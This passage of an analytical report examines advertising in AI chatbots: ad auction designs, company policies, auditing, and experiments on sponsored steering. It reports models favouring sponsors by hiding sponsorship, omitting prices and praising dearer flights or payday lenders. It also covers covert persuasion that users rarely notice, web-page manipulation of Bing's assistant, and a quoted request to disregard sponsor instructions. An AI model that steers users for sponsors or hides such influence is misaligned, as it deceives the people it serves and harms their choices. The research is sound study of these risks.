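OpenAI says its system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, so its relevance weight may include more than the chance of a click. The auction would remain truthful with any weight that doesn't depend on the bids, as long as the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Multiplying the robot advertisement's bid by a weight of only 0.1 still gives a score above zero, so it wins whenever no better advertisement is available. Subtracting the user's loss from the bid can instead push the score below zero and leave the space empty. ChatGPT's relevance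 and policy checks can also leave it empty, which makes them closer to a ban than to a charge.

### What other companies promise

Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026. They found no production system with a disclosed auction for inserting paid content into generated text, although researchers had already designed several such auctions.

| Product | Stated position in May 2026, as reported by Qiu and Mei |
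|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no unsolicited product placements |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Advertisements below the reply, with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the generated summary |

Anthropic's policy is the simplest to check, because any advertisement would break it. It also avoids the robot advertisement under reply A, but forgoes the revenue. Google's policy is the loosest of the three about position, since readers can more easily mistake an advertisement inside a summary for part of it. These advertisements come from existing Google advertising campaigns, and the usual ranking systems choose among them. In January 2026, however, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in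 its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

Model-written introductions make the boundary a little less clear. A sentence explaining why a vacuum advertisement fits the conversation may be neutral, but it comes from the same company as the answer and probably sounds similar. A user could mistake it for a recommendation even though the answer above it hasn't changed.

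### What outsiders can test

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost tiers. Such evidence can show whether some groups see more advertisements than others, which matters for fairness and for protecting vulnerable people, but it can't show whether advertising influences the answers. Even a complete record of every advertisement and reply wouldn't settle that question, because a model may recommend an advertised product on its merits, and the advertising system chooses products that fit the conversation.

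Technical observation has a similar limit. For *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi captured traffic from phones whose owners had consented. The ads arrived in the same data stream as ChatGPT's replies, and tracking code on merchants' websites reported product views back to OpenAI. The shared stream shows only how the ads and replies reach the phone. Different models could still have produced them, so it doesn't establish a breach of separation.

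Researchers could test answer independence by asking the same question many times from free accounts that show advertisements and from free accounts that have opted out, with memory switched off in both. If answer independence holds, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. This standard is much easier to audit than a user term, because any reliable difference counts as a violation and nobody has to decide how much it matters. Detecting a small bias would still take hundreds of replies from each group, and the researchers would need to be sure that both groups were using the same model.

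Comparing accounts with and without advertisements would not detect any bias towards advertisers that OpenAI might have introduced in training, because both groups would receive equally biased answers. To detect that bias, an auditor would need access to the training records or to a version of the model trained without commercial data.

OpenAI's measurements don't fill this gap either. In March 2026 the company reported that advertisements had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but a user who can't tell that an answer has changed has no reason to trust it less.

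### Selling the next question

A chatbot can also influence what the user asks. Many assistants suggest follow-up questions that the user can click, and Bhawalkar and colleagues ask how a platform might sell those suggestions. Advertisers could then pay to affect which answers the user receives, even if they had no influence on the content of each answer.

In their model, a platform has one advertising space and doesn't know exactly what the user wants. It shows her one suggestion, learns from whether she clicks, and then picks an advertisement. Each advertiser reports a base value, and the platform already knows how likely each type of user is to buy. VCG chooses the suggestion and the advertisement together to maximise the advertisers' expected value.

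In their example, a user asks about running shoes. She is equally likely to be an experienced trail runner, a beginner trail runner, an experienced road runner or a beginner road runner. Advertiser 1 sells professional trail shoes and earns $50 per sale. Its chance of a sale is 90% if she is an experienced trail runner, 30% if she is a beginner trail runner and zero if she runs on roads. Advertiser 2 sells road shoes and earns $30 per sale. Its chance of a sale is 80% if she is a beginner road runner, 40% if she is an experienced road runner and zero if she runs on trails.

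| Suggestion | If she clicks | If she doesn't | Expected value to advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | 50% chance; trail shoes worth 30 | 50% chance; road shoes worth 18 | 24 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | 25% chance; trail shoes worth 45 | 75% chance; road shoes worth 12 | 20.25 |

VCG picks the first suggestion. Neither advertiser pays anything, because neither would be better off under the other suggestion if its rival were absent. If the platform had sold the space without asking anything, it would have earned 9, because the two advertisers would have competed for the same undivided group of users.

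This seems to benefit the user, who gets a more relevant advertisement after one click. But the model rules out steering by assuming that a suggestion can only reveal what she wants, not change it. For example, a road runner who sees a suggestion about trails remains a road runner.

Suppose instead that the platform could word the first suggestion more temptingly, so that one road runner in five clicks on it and becomes as likely to buy trail shoes as a real trail runner. Then 60% of users click, and the trail shoes are worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to advertiser 1. The road shoes are worth 0.4 × 18 = 7.20 to advertiser 2. The total of 25.20 exceeds the neutral wording's 24, so VCG selects the tempting version. Advertiser 1 pays 1.80, the value advertiser 2 loses, with nothing added for the harm to road runners who end up with the wrong shoes.

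A platform could add a user term here too, but it would have to estimate the value of the whole conversation that might follow each suggestion. Without that term, a question like "Can I keep using my old shoes?" is unlikely to be suggested, because its most useful answer often leads to no sale.

Another problem arises when the suggestion and the advertisement are sold in two separate VCG auctions. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that advertisers then bid for a suggestion according to the profit they expect in the second auction. A question that reveals exactly what the user wants may bring two close rivals into competition and leave neither with much profit, so neither bids for it. In their construction with 30 advertisers, an uninformative question can win even though the revealing one would produce about ten times as much value, and this ratio grows without limit as the number of advertisers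 increases. A user who wanted help narrowing her choice would get a vague question because advertisers preferred not to compete.

Bhawalkar and colleagues warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires "utmost care" and do not claim that companies should adopt the design. Search engines have generally kept payments out of their suggested queries. The search company Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions, but Qiu and Mei note that it has reportedly phased them out.

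### Influence that leaves the answer alone

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four levels, each harder for users to notice than the last. Answer independence addresses the first two well, but it is less clear how well it addresses the other two.

| Level | What changes | Vacuum example | Does answer independence forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | The product that the reply names | The reply recommends the robot | Yes |
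| 2. Content framing | The facts or categories that the reply emphasises | The reply treats robots as the normal choice for a flat | Yes, though a breach is hard to detect |
| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user does next | A button offers to compare robot vacuums | Only if the button counts as part of the answer |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user wants over the longer term | Months of small hints make a robot seem essential | Only if the rule covers training and memory |

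The third level can have a large effect without changing any answer. Qiu and Mei calculate the chance that a user ends up with a product by multiplying the probability of each situation she might reach next by her chance of choosing the product there, then adding the results. Suppose the chatbot answers every question honestly, and half the people who ask about robots buy one, compared with 2% of everyone else. If 10% of users ask, 6.8% of all users buy (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%). If a prominent suggestion raises the share who ask to 30%, the share who buy rises to 16.4%.

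Defenders of separation can close this route by extending the rule to suggested questions, default options and the order of results. That seems right, and it requires little change to their position, because the argument for keeping payments out of the answer applies equally to the question that leads to it.

Payments are harder to keep out of training. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. A company could do this unintentionally. Suppose it tests two versions of the answering model that users rate equally helpful, but one gets 4% more clicks on advertisements because it tends to end its replies with options for buying something. If the company picks that version because of the clicks, advertising has influenced every later answer, even though no advertiser has paid for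 a particular word and the answering and advertising systems share no code.

OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which on a plain reading forbids this. But separate code doesn't enforce that rule, because people at the company decide which results to look at when they choose a model. A stronger rule would keep advertising data away from the teams that train and select the answering model, and let an auditor check. Defenders can also point out that this drift is weaker than an auction inside the reply. It may make answers more commercial overall, but it gives the robot's maker no direct way to buy a recommendation over its rival.

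Personalisation works in the other direction, using the conversation to choose the advertisement. Depending on a user's settings, ChatGPT can draw on past chats and earlier interactions with advertisements as well as the current topic. Someone who has spent weeks discussing her exhaustion may be unusually easy to persuade when an advertisement for supplements appears, and answer independence doesn't address that. OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate figures and lets users turn personalisation off. These measures protect her privacy and give her some control, but an advertiser can still benefit, without knowing who she is, if the system shows her its advertisement when she is easy to persuade.

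Advertisers can also steer a chatbot without paying the platform. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated web pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Separation doesn't stop this, and might encourage it by leaving advertisers no way to pay for influence. An auction wouldn't stop it either, since an advertiser could manipulate web pages and bid as well. But a platform that sells no influence over its answers has a clear reason to fight the manipulation, because it gains nothing from it.

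The rule of keeping payments out of the answer fits poorly when the chatbot acts for the user instead of answering her. If she asks it to buy a vacuum, it might look at one shop and ignore the rest. Qiu and Mei point out that choosing a tool or service this way excludes every alternative, whereas a search engine that favours its own products usually leaves competitors further down the page. There may also be no visible answer to protect and no labelled space for ads beside it. The equivalent rule would be that payments can't affect which shops the chatbot visits or what it buys there.

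### What happens when the rules change

In February 2026, OpenAI barred advertisements from appearing near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the rules since March. This may not break the February promise, because OpenAI can accept an advertisement for a health product without showing it beside a conversation about illness. But it shows that the limits around the core rule can change within months.

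Advertising formats are changing too. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The business could then influence a whole conversation inside ChatGPT, although the user has chosen to enter it. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI said it also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. A label on the original advertisement may be enough for someone who remembers clicking it, but it is less useful to someone who has been chatting for ten minutes and thinks of everything in the app as ChatGPT.

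When the ads began, Battelle argued in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that OpenAI's promises left plenty of room for this. The company had reserved the right to add ad formats and ways of buying ads, and it now has a large financial reason to use that right. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI is targeting $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030.

OpenAI lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", and defenders of separation have a good reason to prefer that kind of promise to a formula. Both depend on the platform keeping to them, but a formula can be changed gradually. A platform that charges advertisers for harm could lower the user weight from 1 to 0.6 without changing the reply in the vacuum example. A further cut to 0.4 would switch the recommendation to the robot, and users could not connect the new advice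 with the changed setting. A platform that had ruled out any influence from payments would have to announce the change or break an explicit promise, and employees, advertisers and researchers comparing answers would each have some chance of noticing.

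## How far sponsored instructions steer models and whether users notice

The vacuum example assumes that a steered chatbot recommends the robot to nearly everyone and that everyone takes the advice. But a model might ignore a sponsor's instruction, and shoppers might not follow its recommendation. If both happened often, users would lose little under any payment rule, and advertisers would have little harm to pay for.

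### What models do for a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested 23 models from seven families on seven kinds of conflict between a user and a sponsor. In most of the tests, the model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users don't normally see) included a suggestion, not an order, to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as its rival. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, amount of reasoning, and rich or poor customer.

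| What the model could do for the sponsor | How often it did |
|---|---|
| Recommend the dearer of two similar flights | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| Bring up the sponsored flight when the user has asked to book another | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88%, Gemini 3 Pro 80% |
| Describe it more favourably than the user's choice | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, GPT-5.1 36%, Claude 4.5 Opus 2% |
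| Leave out that it is sponsored | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89%, all models 65% |
| Leave out its price | Qwen 3 Next 24%, GPT-5.1 3%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| Promote a study service after solving the user's maths problem | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| Recommend a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 1% or less |

The figures for favourable descriptions, sponsorship and prices cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. In the basic test, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

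Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers. The models steered users through selection, emphasis and omission. A rule that banned only false claims would have missed nearly all of this steering, although not disclosing the sponsorship may break American rules on deceptive advertising.

A model can also behave well in one test and badly in another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. On lenders and study aids, GPT-5.1 did the opposite of Claude, promoting the lenders but not the study aids. A platform would have to test its own model on the kinds of advertisement it carries, and retest it after every update.

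An instruction to protect the user may not help either. With a system prompt to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently at rates above 90%. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). That is arguably reasonable, since a rich traveller misses the money less, but she still gets nothing for the extra money she spends. For an auction, this means that the same steering instruction harms some people more than others.

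### The replication and the table request

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original set. The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500 and the alternative $500–700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%, so the basic result holds beyond the original set of models.

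Their first attempt gave very different numbers, because the original paper's description left out details that turned out to matter:

- A second language model, the judge, graded the replies, and it had a limit of 64 tokens. One judge spent them all on reasoning and returned no verdict. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%.
- Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The program stored an empty reply and never graded it.
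- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsor" there, and concluded that the user knew about the sponsorship. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, when the original paper had led them to expect about 96%.

Even with these errors fixed, the results depended on the judge. Three judges graded the same replies from the open-weight models and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. A gap of ten or twenty points between two studies may therefore come from the grading.

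Maier and colleagues also report that their estimate for GPT-3.5, 0.81, is close to the 0.86 in Wu and colleagues' original study. The match seems to be a coincidence, because the two figures appear to be in different units. The 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while the original figures all lie between 0 and 1 and seem to be probabilities already.

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues had also found that models responded less consistently to commissions than to users' circumstances. This matters for auction design because a higher bid must buy more influence, and telling a model what each sponsor pays doesn't reliably achieve that. A platform that wanted to use VCG's choice rule would need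 something like MOSAIC instead.

Maier and colleagues then asked what a user could do about steering. They added one of four short requests to the user's message:

| Request | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
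| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request, about thirty tokens long, nearly eliminated the effect. Only one of the twelve models stayed above 1%, at 8%. The request asks for a table and tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and the second instruction alone was nearly as effective. That instruction suits flights, where the traveller knows that price is what matters and the model has the full list. The vacuum buyer doesn't know what to compare, and a neutral table could still omit how well each vacuum picks up cat hair.

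Payday loans are the worst case. When the user described money troubles and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, 1,158 of 1,200 replies mentioned a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan". The count includes any reply that warned against the loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put this error below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish a figure that small. They did not try the table request here, and they doubt that someone in financial distress can shop around. The payday loan case supports the earlier argument for banning the most harmful advertisements before bidding starts.

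### Whether people follow the model

The tests so far measure what models write. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found that an assistant built on GPT-4 could shift people's product choices without their noticing.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a much fuller test, asking 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books that people saw to be "sponsored". They compared five arrangements, with about 400 people using each. Four of the arrangements used a chatbot running one of five leading models.

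| Arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Average rating of the experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 3.85 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.16 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.03 |
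| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.08 |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's list added about 7 points, and instructions to persuade added about 41, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote. This is good evidence for keeping payments out of the answer. But the chatbot without instructions to persuade didn't fully separate ads from answers, because it listed sponsored books without labels among its own suggestions.

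The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every description. But the best predictor of whether a reader chose a sponsored book was how the chatbots treated the others, which they described with caveats or dismissed in a flat sentence. Outright false praise was rare. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these techniques experimentally, so the link may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade. If the link is causal, an advertiser could gain most from a reply that says little about its own product and even less about competing ones.

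If we take the 41 points as a measure of steering strength, we can redo the vacuum example with a steered reply that changes the minds of 41% of users instead of all of them. Reply B is then worth about 3.30 to the robot's maker instead of 8, and the user's expected loss is about 3.70 instead of 9. The figures for the cordless model shrink in the same proportion, so weaker steering reduces the amounts at stake without changing which reply wins at any given user weight, even when the auction ignores the user.

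The book experiment doesn't show whether steering harmed readers. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as any others, and a reader who switched to one may have lost nothing. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, so anyone steered to the other was worse off whatever their tastes. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people's choices, but by significantly less.

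### What disclosure does

In the book experiment, the label and warning raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 percentage points. That fall is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the label and warning may have reduced sponsored choices by more than 5.7 points. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the two groups took part in separate studies, one in January and the other in February.

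Greubel and colleagues similarly found that presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Labels can also fail because users don't notice them. For *Ads that Talk Back*, 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements, or one that included labelled ones. According to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026), half of those who received labelled advertisements did not notice any advertising language.

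*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People were less persuaded when a notice disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and 79% of the 497 who saw the notice remembered it afterwards. Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do may work better than tagging a product. That can't fully explain why the results differ, though, because Salvi and colleagues also warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books. For now it seems safest to assume that disclosure helps people notice steering more than it helps them resist it. If so, most of the harm would remain on a platform that relied on labels, and the platform would still need to charge advertisers for it.

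### How often steering gets a chance

All these participants had a task that gave the chatbot an opening to steer them, which ordinary use may not provide. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant was instructed to argue against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

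The main obstacle to changing people's views was that many never discussed the topic. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to bring up economic topics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. When the researchers instead paid people to discuss social media, a similarly slanted assistant moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the change remained three weeks later.

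Someone who asks a chatbot which vacuum to buy has already raised the subject, whereas the political chatbot had to wait for an opening, so the book and fund experiments are a better guide to the reply that shopper would get. The political result is more relevant to the slow shaping of what users want, and it suggests that such shaping is harder than it sounds, at least for a chatbot that has to avoid arousing suspicion. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) also cites a count from 2025 in which requests for product and service recommendations made up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

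### What the experiments can show

In these experiments, researchers told a model what to promote, then recorded what it wrote or what people chose. None of the experiments involved an auction or payments from advertisers. The results show how far someone who controls the instructions can steer a model, but not how much harm an auction would do, because an auction favours the advertisers with the most to gain, and they may do more or less harm than sponsors picked at random.

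Maier and colleagues used developers' interfaces rather than a public chatbot, so their results may not carry over exactly to what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's public website and to its developer interface, less than a second apart. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their displayed source websites.

An unsponsored reply is not necessarily a good one either. Zac and Gal tested chatbot recommendations on real purchases in a laboratory in *The price of advice*. According to ProMarket's summary, they found that chatbots sent shoppers to established brands at higher prices without a clear improvement in quality. An auction that measures harm relative to the reference model's answer would count that loss as zero.

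Evidence is thinnest on later satisfaction. Salvi and colleagues asked people how they felt at the end of the session and offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the arrangements. This suggests that the persuaded readers wanted what they had chosen at that moment. Salvi and colleagues did not ask them a month later whether they had enjoyed the book, and they ultimately gave them its price in cash. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that, in this kind of research, which product a model selects does not show how much the buyer benefits.

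*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of an AI sales agent on 85 shopping sites. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent, while returns, cancellations, claims and complaints stayed within limits set in advance. These results are reassuring about sales agents in shops, where customers know the agent works for the seller. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that people treat as impartial, because a buyer who never learns that a better product existed has no reason to return the one she bought.

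### Why complaints and lost custom are weak checks

Users can complain about steering only if they suspect it. In the book experiment, covert persuasion led 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, compared with the neutral chatbot, but only 4 more in 100 reported any bias, a difference that could be due to chance. A platform would therefore detect almost none of this steering by monitoring complaints. Satisfaction scores would not reveal it either, since people rated the openly persuasive chatbot exactly as highly as the neutral one. Ordinary quality tests may not help much, because *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve advertisements lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

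Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that chatbots often recommend different products when someone repeats a request word for word. A shopper therefore can't tell an advertiser's influence from chance by asking again, and Qiu and Mei point out that users can't discount influence they can't perceive.

Losing customers is a slower check and can fail in more ways. The user has to discover that the purchase was poor, trace it to the chatbot's advice and believe that another chatbot would have done better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, found that people will pay for better recommendations but underestimate how much they would gain from them, so even users who compare chatbots may not switch.

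When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page, which could be chance. But no real platform tells shoppers afterward how it tried to influence them.

The vacuum example gives a rough idea of how this affects a platform's incentives. Suppose the platform loses as much as the user does if she notices the steering, and nothing if she doesn't. A platform that cared only about profit would then act as if the user weight were the share of people who notice. In the book experiment, that share was 0.15 with covert persuasion, 0.22 with open persuasion, and 0.40 with a warning and labels. The robot wins at any weight below 0.5, so it would win in all three cases.

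## Whether the user's loss can be measured well enough to charge for it

To charge the robot's maker for misleading the user, a platform would need a figure for her loss. The vacuum example assumed what each reply was worth to her. A real platform has to estimate these values before it knows what she will buy, and the estimates have to be in dollars so that it can add them to the bids. An error of a few dollars can be enough to put the robot first.

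The auction also tends to favour replies whose value to the user is overestimated. It picks the reply with the highest sum of bids and estimated user value, so when two replies are otherwise equal, the one the platform overrates more will win. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the general problem. In one of its simulations, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive normally, but not when a program controls some of the cars and optimises for speed. Similarly, a measure that works on a chatbot's ordinary replies may fail on the replies that advertisers pay for.

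| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How an advertiser could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | How unusual the reply is | Whether the change helps or harms her | Make small changes that matter a lot |
| Similarity to an ad-free reply | Shared words and topics | Which product the reply favours | Keep the text and swap the product |
| A model acting as judge | Fluency, relevance and apparent fit | Her private needs and facts the judge can't check | Test many versions and submit the top scorer |
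| Clicks | Her interest | Whether she is glad later | Use urgency and curiosity |
| Ratings | How she feels after the chat | Faults she hasn't found yet | Flatter her and promise too much |
| Later outcomes | Returns, complaints and whether the product worked | The better product she never heard of | Sell things whose faults appear late or never |

### What KL divergence charges for

MOSAIC charges advertisers for moving the model away from its unsponsored behaviour, and Soumalias and colleagues treat closeness to the reference model as usefulness to the user. Suppose the reference model gives a brand-pushing reply 1% of the time, a lone advertiser values that reply at 6, and τ, the price of moving away from the reference model, is 1. The auction multiplies the reply's weight by $e^6 \approx 403$, so its probability becomes

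$$\frac{0.01 \times 403.4}{0.01 \times 403.4 + 0.99} = \frac{4.03}{5.02} \approx 80.3\%.$$

The advertiser's expected value is 0.803 × 6 = 4.82. Its net gain is the logarithm of 5.02, about 1.61, so it pays 3.20. There is no rival to compensate, and the whole payment is the KL charge:

$$0.803 \ln\frac{0.803}{0.01} + 0.197 \ln\frac{0.197}{0.99} \approx 3.52 - 0.32 = 3.20.$$

The price in this calculation is 3.20 regardless of what the product does. If the reply promotes a slightly overpriced vacuum that leaves the user 10 cents worse off, the expected harm is about 8 cents. If it promotes a dangerous supplement that leaves her 1,000 dollars worse off, it is about 793 dollars.

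The charge depends on how familiar the brand is. If the reference model already gave the reply 20% of the time, the same advertiser would reach 99% and pay only 1.54. An advertiser could therefore lower its charge by first publishing a lot of praise for its robot online. The charge for omissions is also small. If half of the reference model's replies about the robot warn about cat hair, removing the warning from those replies adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence.

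The penalty offers some protection against replies that the reference model almost never gives. An advertiser that values a reply at 6 can make it at most 403 times as likely, so a reply with a one-in-a-million chance stays below one in 2,000. But this protection disappears if the advertiser values the reply at 20.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which rises much faster for rare replies. In the example it is about 63.5, compared with 3.20 for KL. They also prove that optimising an imperfect measure with a large enough χ² penalty can still improve the true goal, provided the measure correlates with that goal on ordinary behaviour. This guarantee doesn't carry over to MOSAIC, because the penalty there restrains the advertisers' own rewards, which generally conflict with what the user wants.

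### When the unsponsored reply is the worse one

KL divergence can never be negative, so a charge based on it counts every departure from the reference model as a loss to the user. That's a mistake if the reference model favours expensive brands without good reason, as chatbots seemed to do in the laboratory study of real purchases. The maker of a better and cheaper vacuum would pay 3.20 to correct that advice, even though the maker arguably deserves a discount.

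Some advertisements help one user and hurt another. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) extends a model of chatbot pricing to cover this, with user utility

$$\theta q (1 - \delta\alpha) + \eta q \alpha - T,$$

where $q$ is the chatbot's quality, $\theta$ is how much the user values it, $\alpha$ is the amount of advertising, $\delta$ is how much the advertising disrupts the answer, $\eta$ is its value in helping her find something suitable and $T$ is her subscription fee. Collecting the terms in $\alpha$ gives $q\alpha(\eta - \theta\delta)$. Advertising therefore helps users with $\theta$ below $\eta/\delta$ and harms those above it. A casual shopper may be glad of a booking link that gets in the way of someone who needs careful analysis. A good charge would be negative for the first and positive for the second, which requires knowing who is asking.

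### Comparing texts and asking a model

In their tests for *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai scored a reply's quality by its similarity to a reply without advertisements. But similar replies can give opposite advice. For example, "The robot copes badly with cat hair" and "The robot copes well with cat hair" differ by one word. Text similarity does poorly even on the easier question of whether an advertisement suits its surroundings. Xu and colleagues found that similarity scores correlated with people's ratings of fit at only 0.27–0.31, compared with 0.55–0.67 for language-model judges.

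The conversion to money is another weak point because, in Han and Dai's auction, the platform picks the scale that turns the relevance of organic content into a value. Halving that scale in their Hawaii example would cut the skin-care brand's minimum bid from about 3.41 to 1.71. The brand's bid of 2 would then be enough to place its advertisement in an answer about sightseeing.

Model judges are more flexible, and researchers already use them in auction designs. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* uses one model judge's scores to measure both the user's experience and the advertisers' revenue, after rescaling the scores because they were often ambiguous. If the judge overrates polished copy, it could overstate both measures.

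In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can stand in for human judges. They collected more than 18,000 human judgments on pairs of replies that differed mainly in where the advertisement appeared. Eight leading models predicted the human verdict (first, second or tie) only 44–50% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and the most consistent model did so in 24%. A small model trained on the human judgments beat all eight, so better judges are possible, but it matched the human verdict only 51% of the time for labelled advertisements and 56% for unlabelled ones.

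Judges also struggle to tell users apart. Turner-Smith and colleagues asked models to predict whether people with particular personalities would click on an advertisement. The personality descriptions changed the models' wording but hardly changed their scores, which mostly followed the quality of the writing. An advertiser with access to a similar judge could generate a thousand descriptions of its robot and submit the one with the highest score.

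### Disagreement about good advice

A judge's errors would be easier to correct if there were an agreed right answer to check against. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, November 2026) shows how rarely there is one. The study gave seven models real Reddit requests for cars, laptops and headphones, then compared their picks with the products that other Reddit users had named. A model's pick matched one of those products only 15–27% of the time.

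They then showed six models their own car recommendation next to one from Reddit, without saying where either came from. The models chose the Reddit car in both orders in only 1.9–6.5% of disagreements. Five of the six consistently chose their own car in about four fifths of cases. The sixth, a small model, chose whichever car came first in a quarter of cases. A platform that used its own model as the judge might therefore overrate the reply that model would have written anyway.

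The Reddit users weren't necessarily right either. The typical car request had five replies with few votes, and some of the product names came from comments that criticised the product. Many requests also have several good answers. Someone who wants a car that is "large and cheap" hasn't said how much extra space is worth to her.

Hallak and colleagues tried a narrower test on 149 requests that specified a type of drivetrain or transmission. Of 3,129 answers, they could confirm that 356 met the requirement and 34 did not. They couldn't classify the rest, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car. This suggests it would be hard to put a dollar figure on the difference between two decent cars. Charging for clear failures, such as recommending a five-seat car to a family of six, seems more feasible, though even that requires good product data.

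### Clicks, ratings and later outcomes

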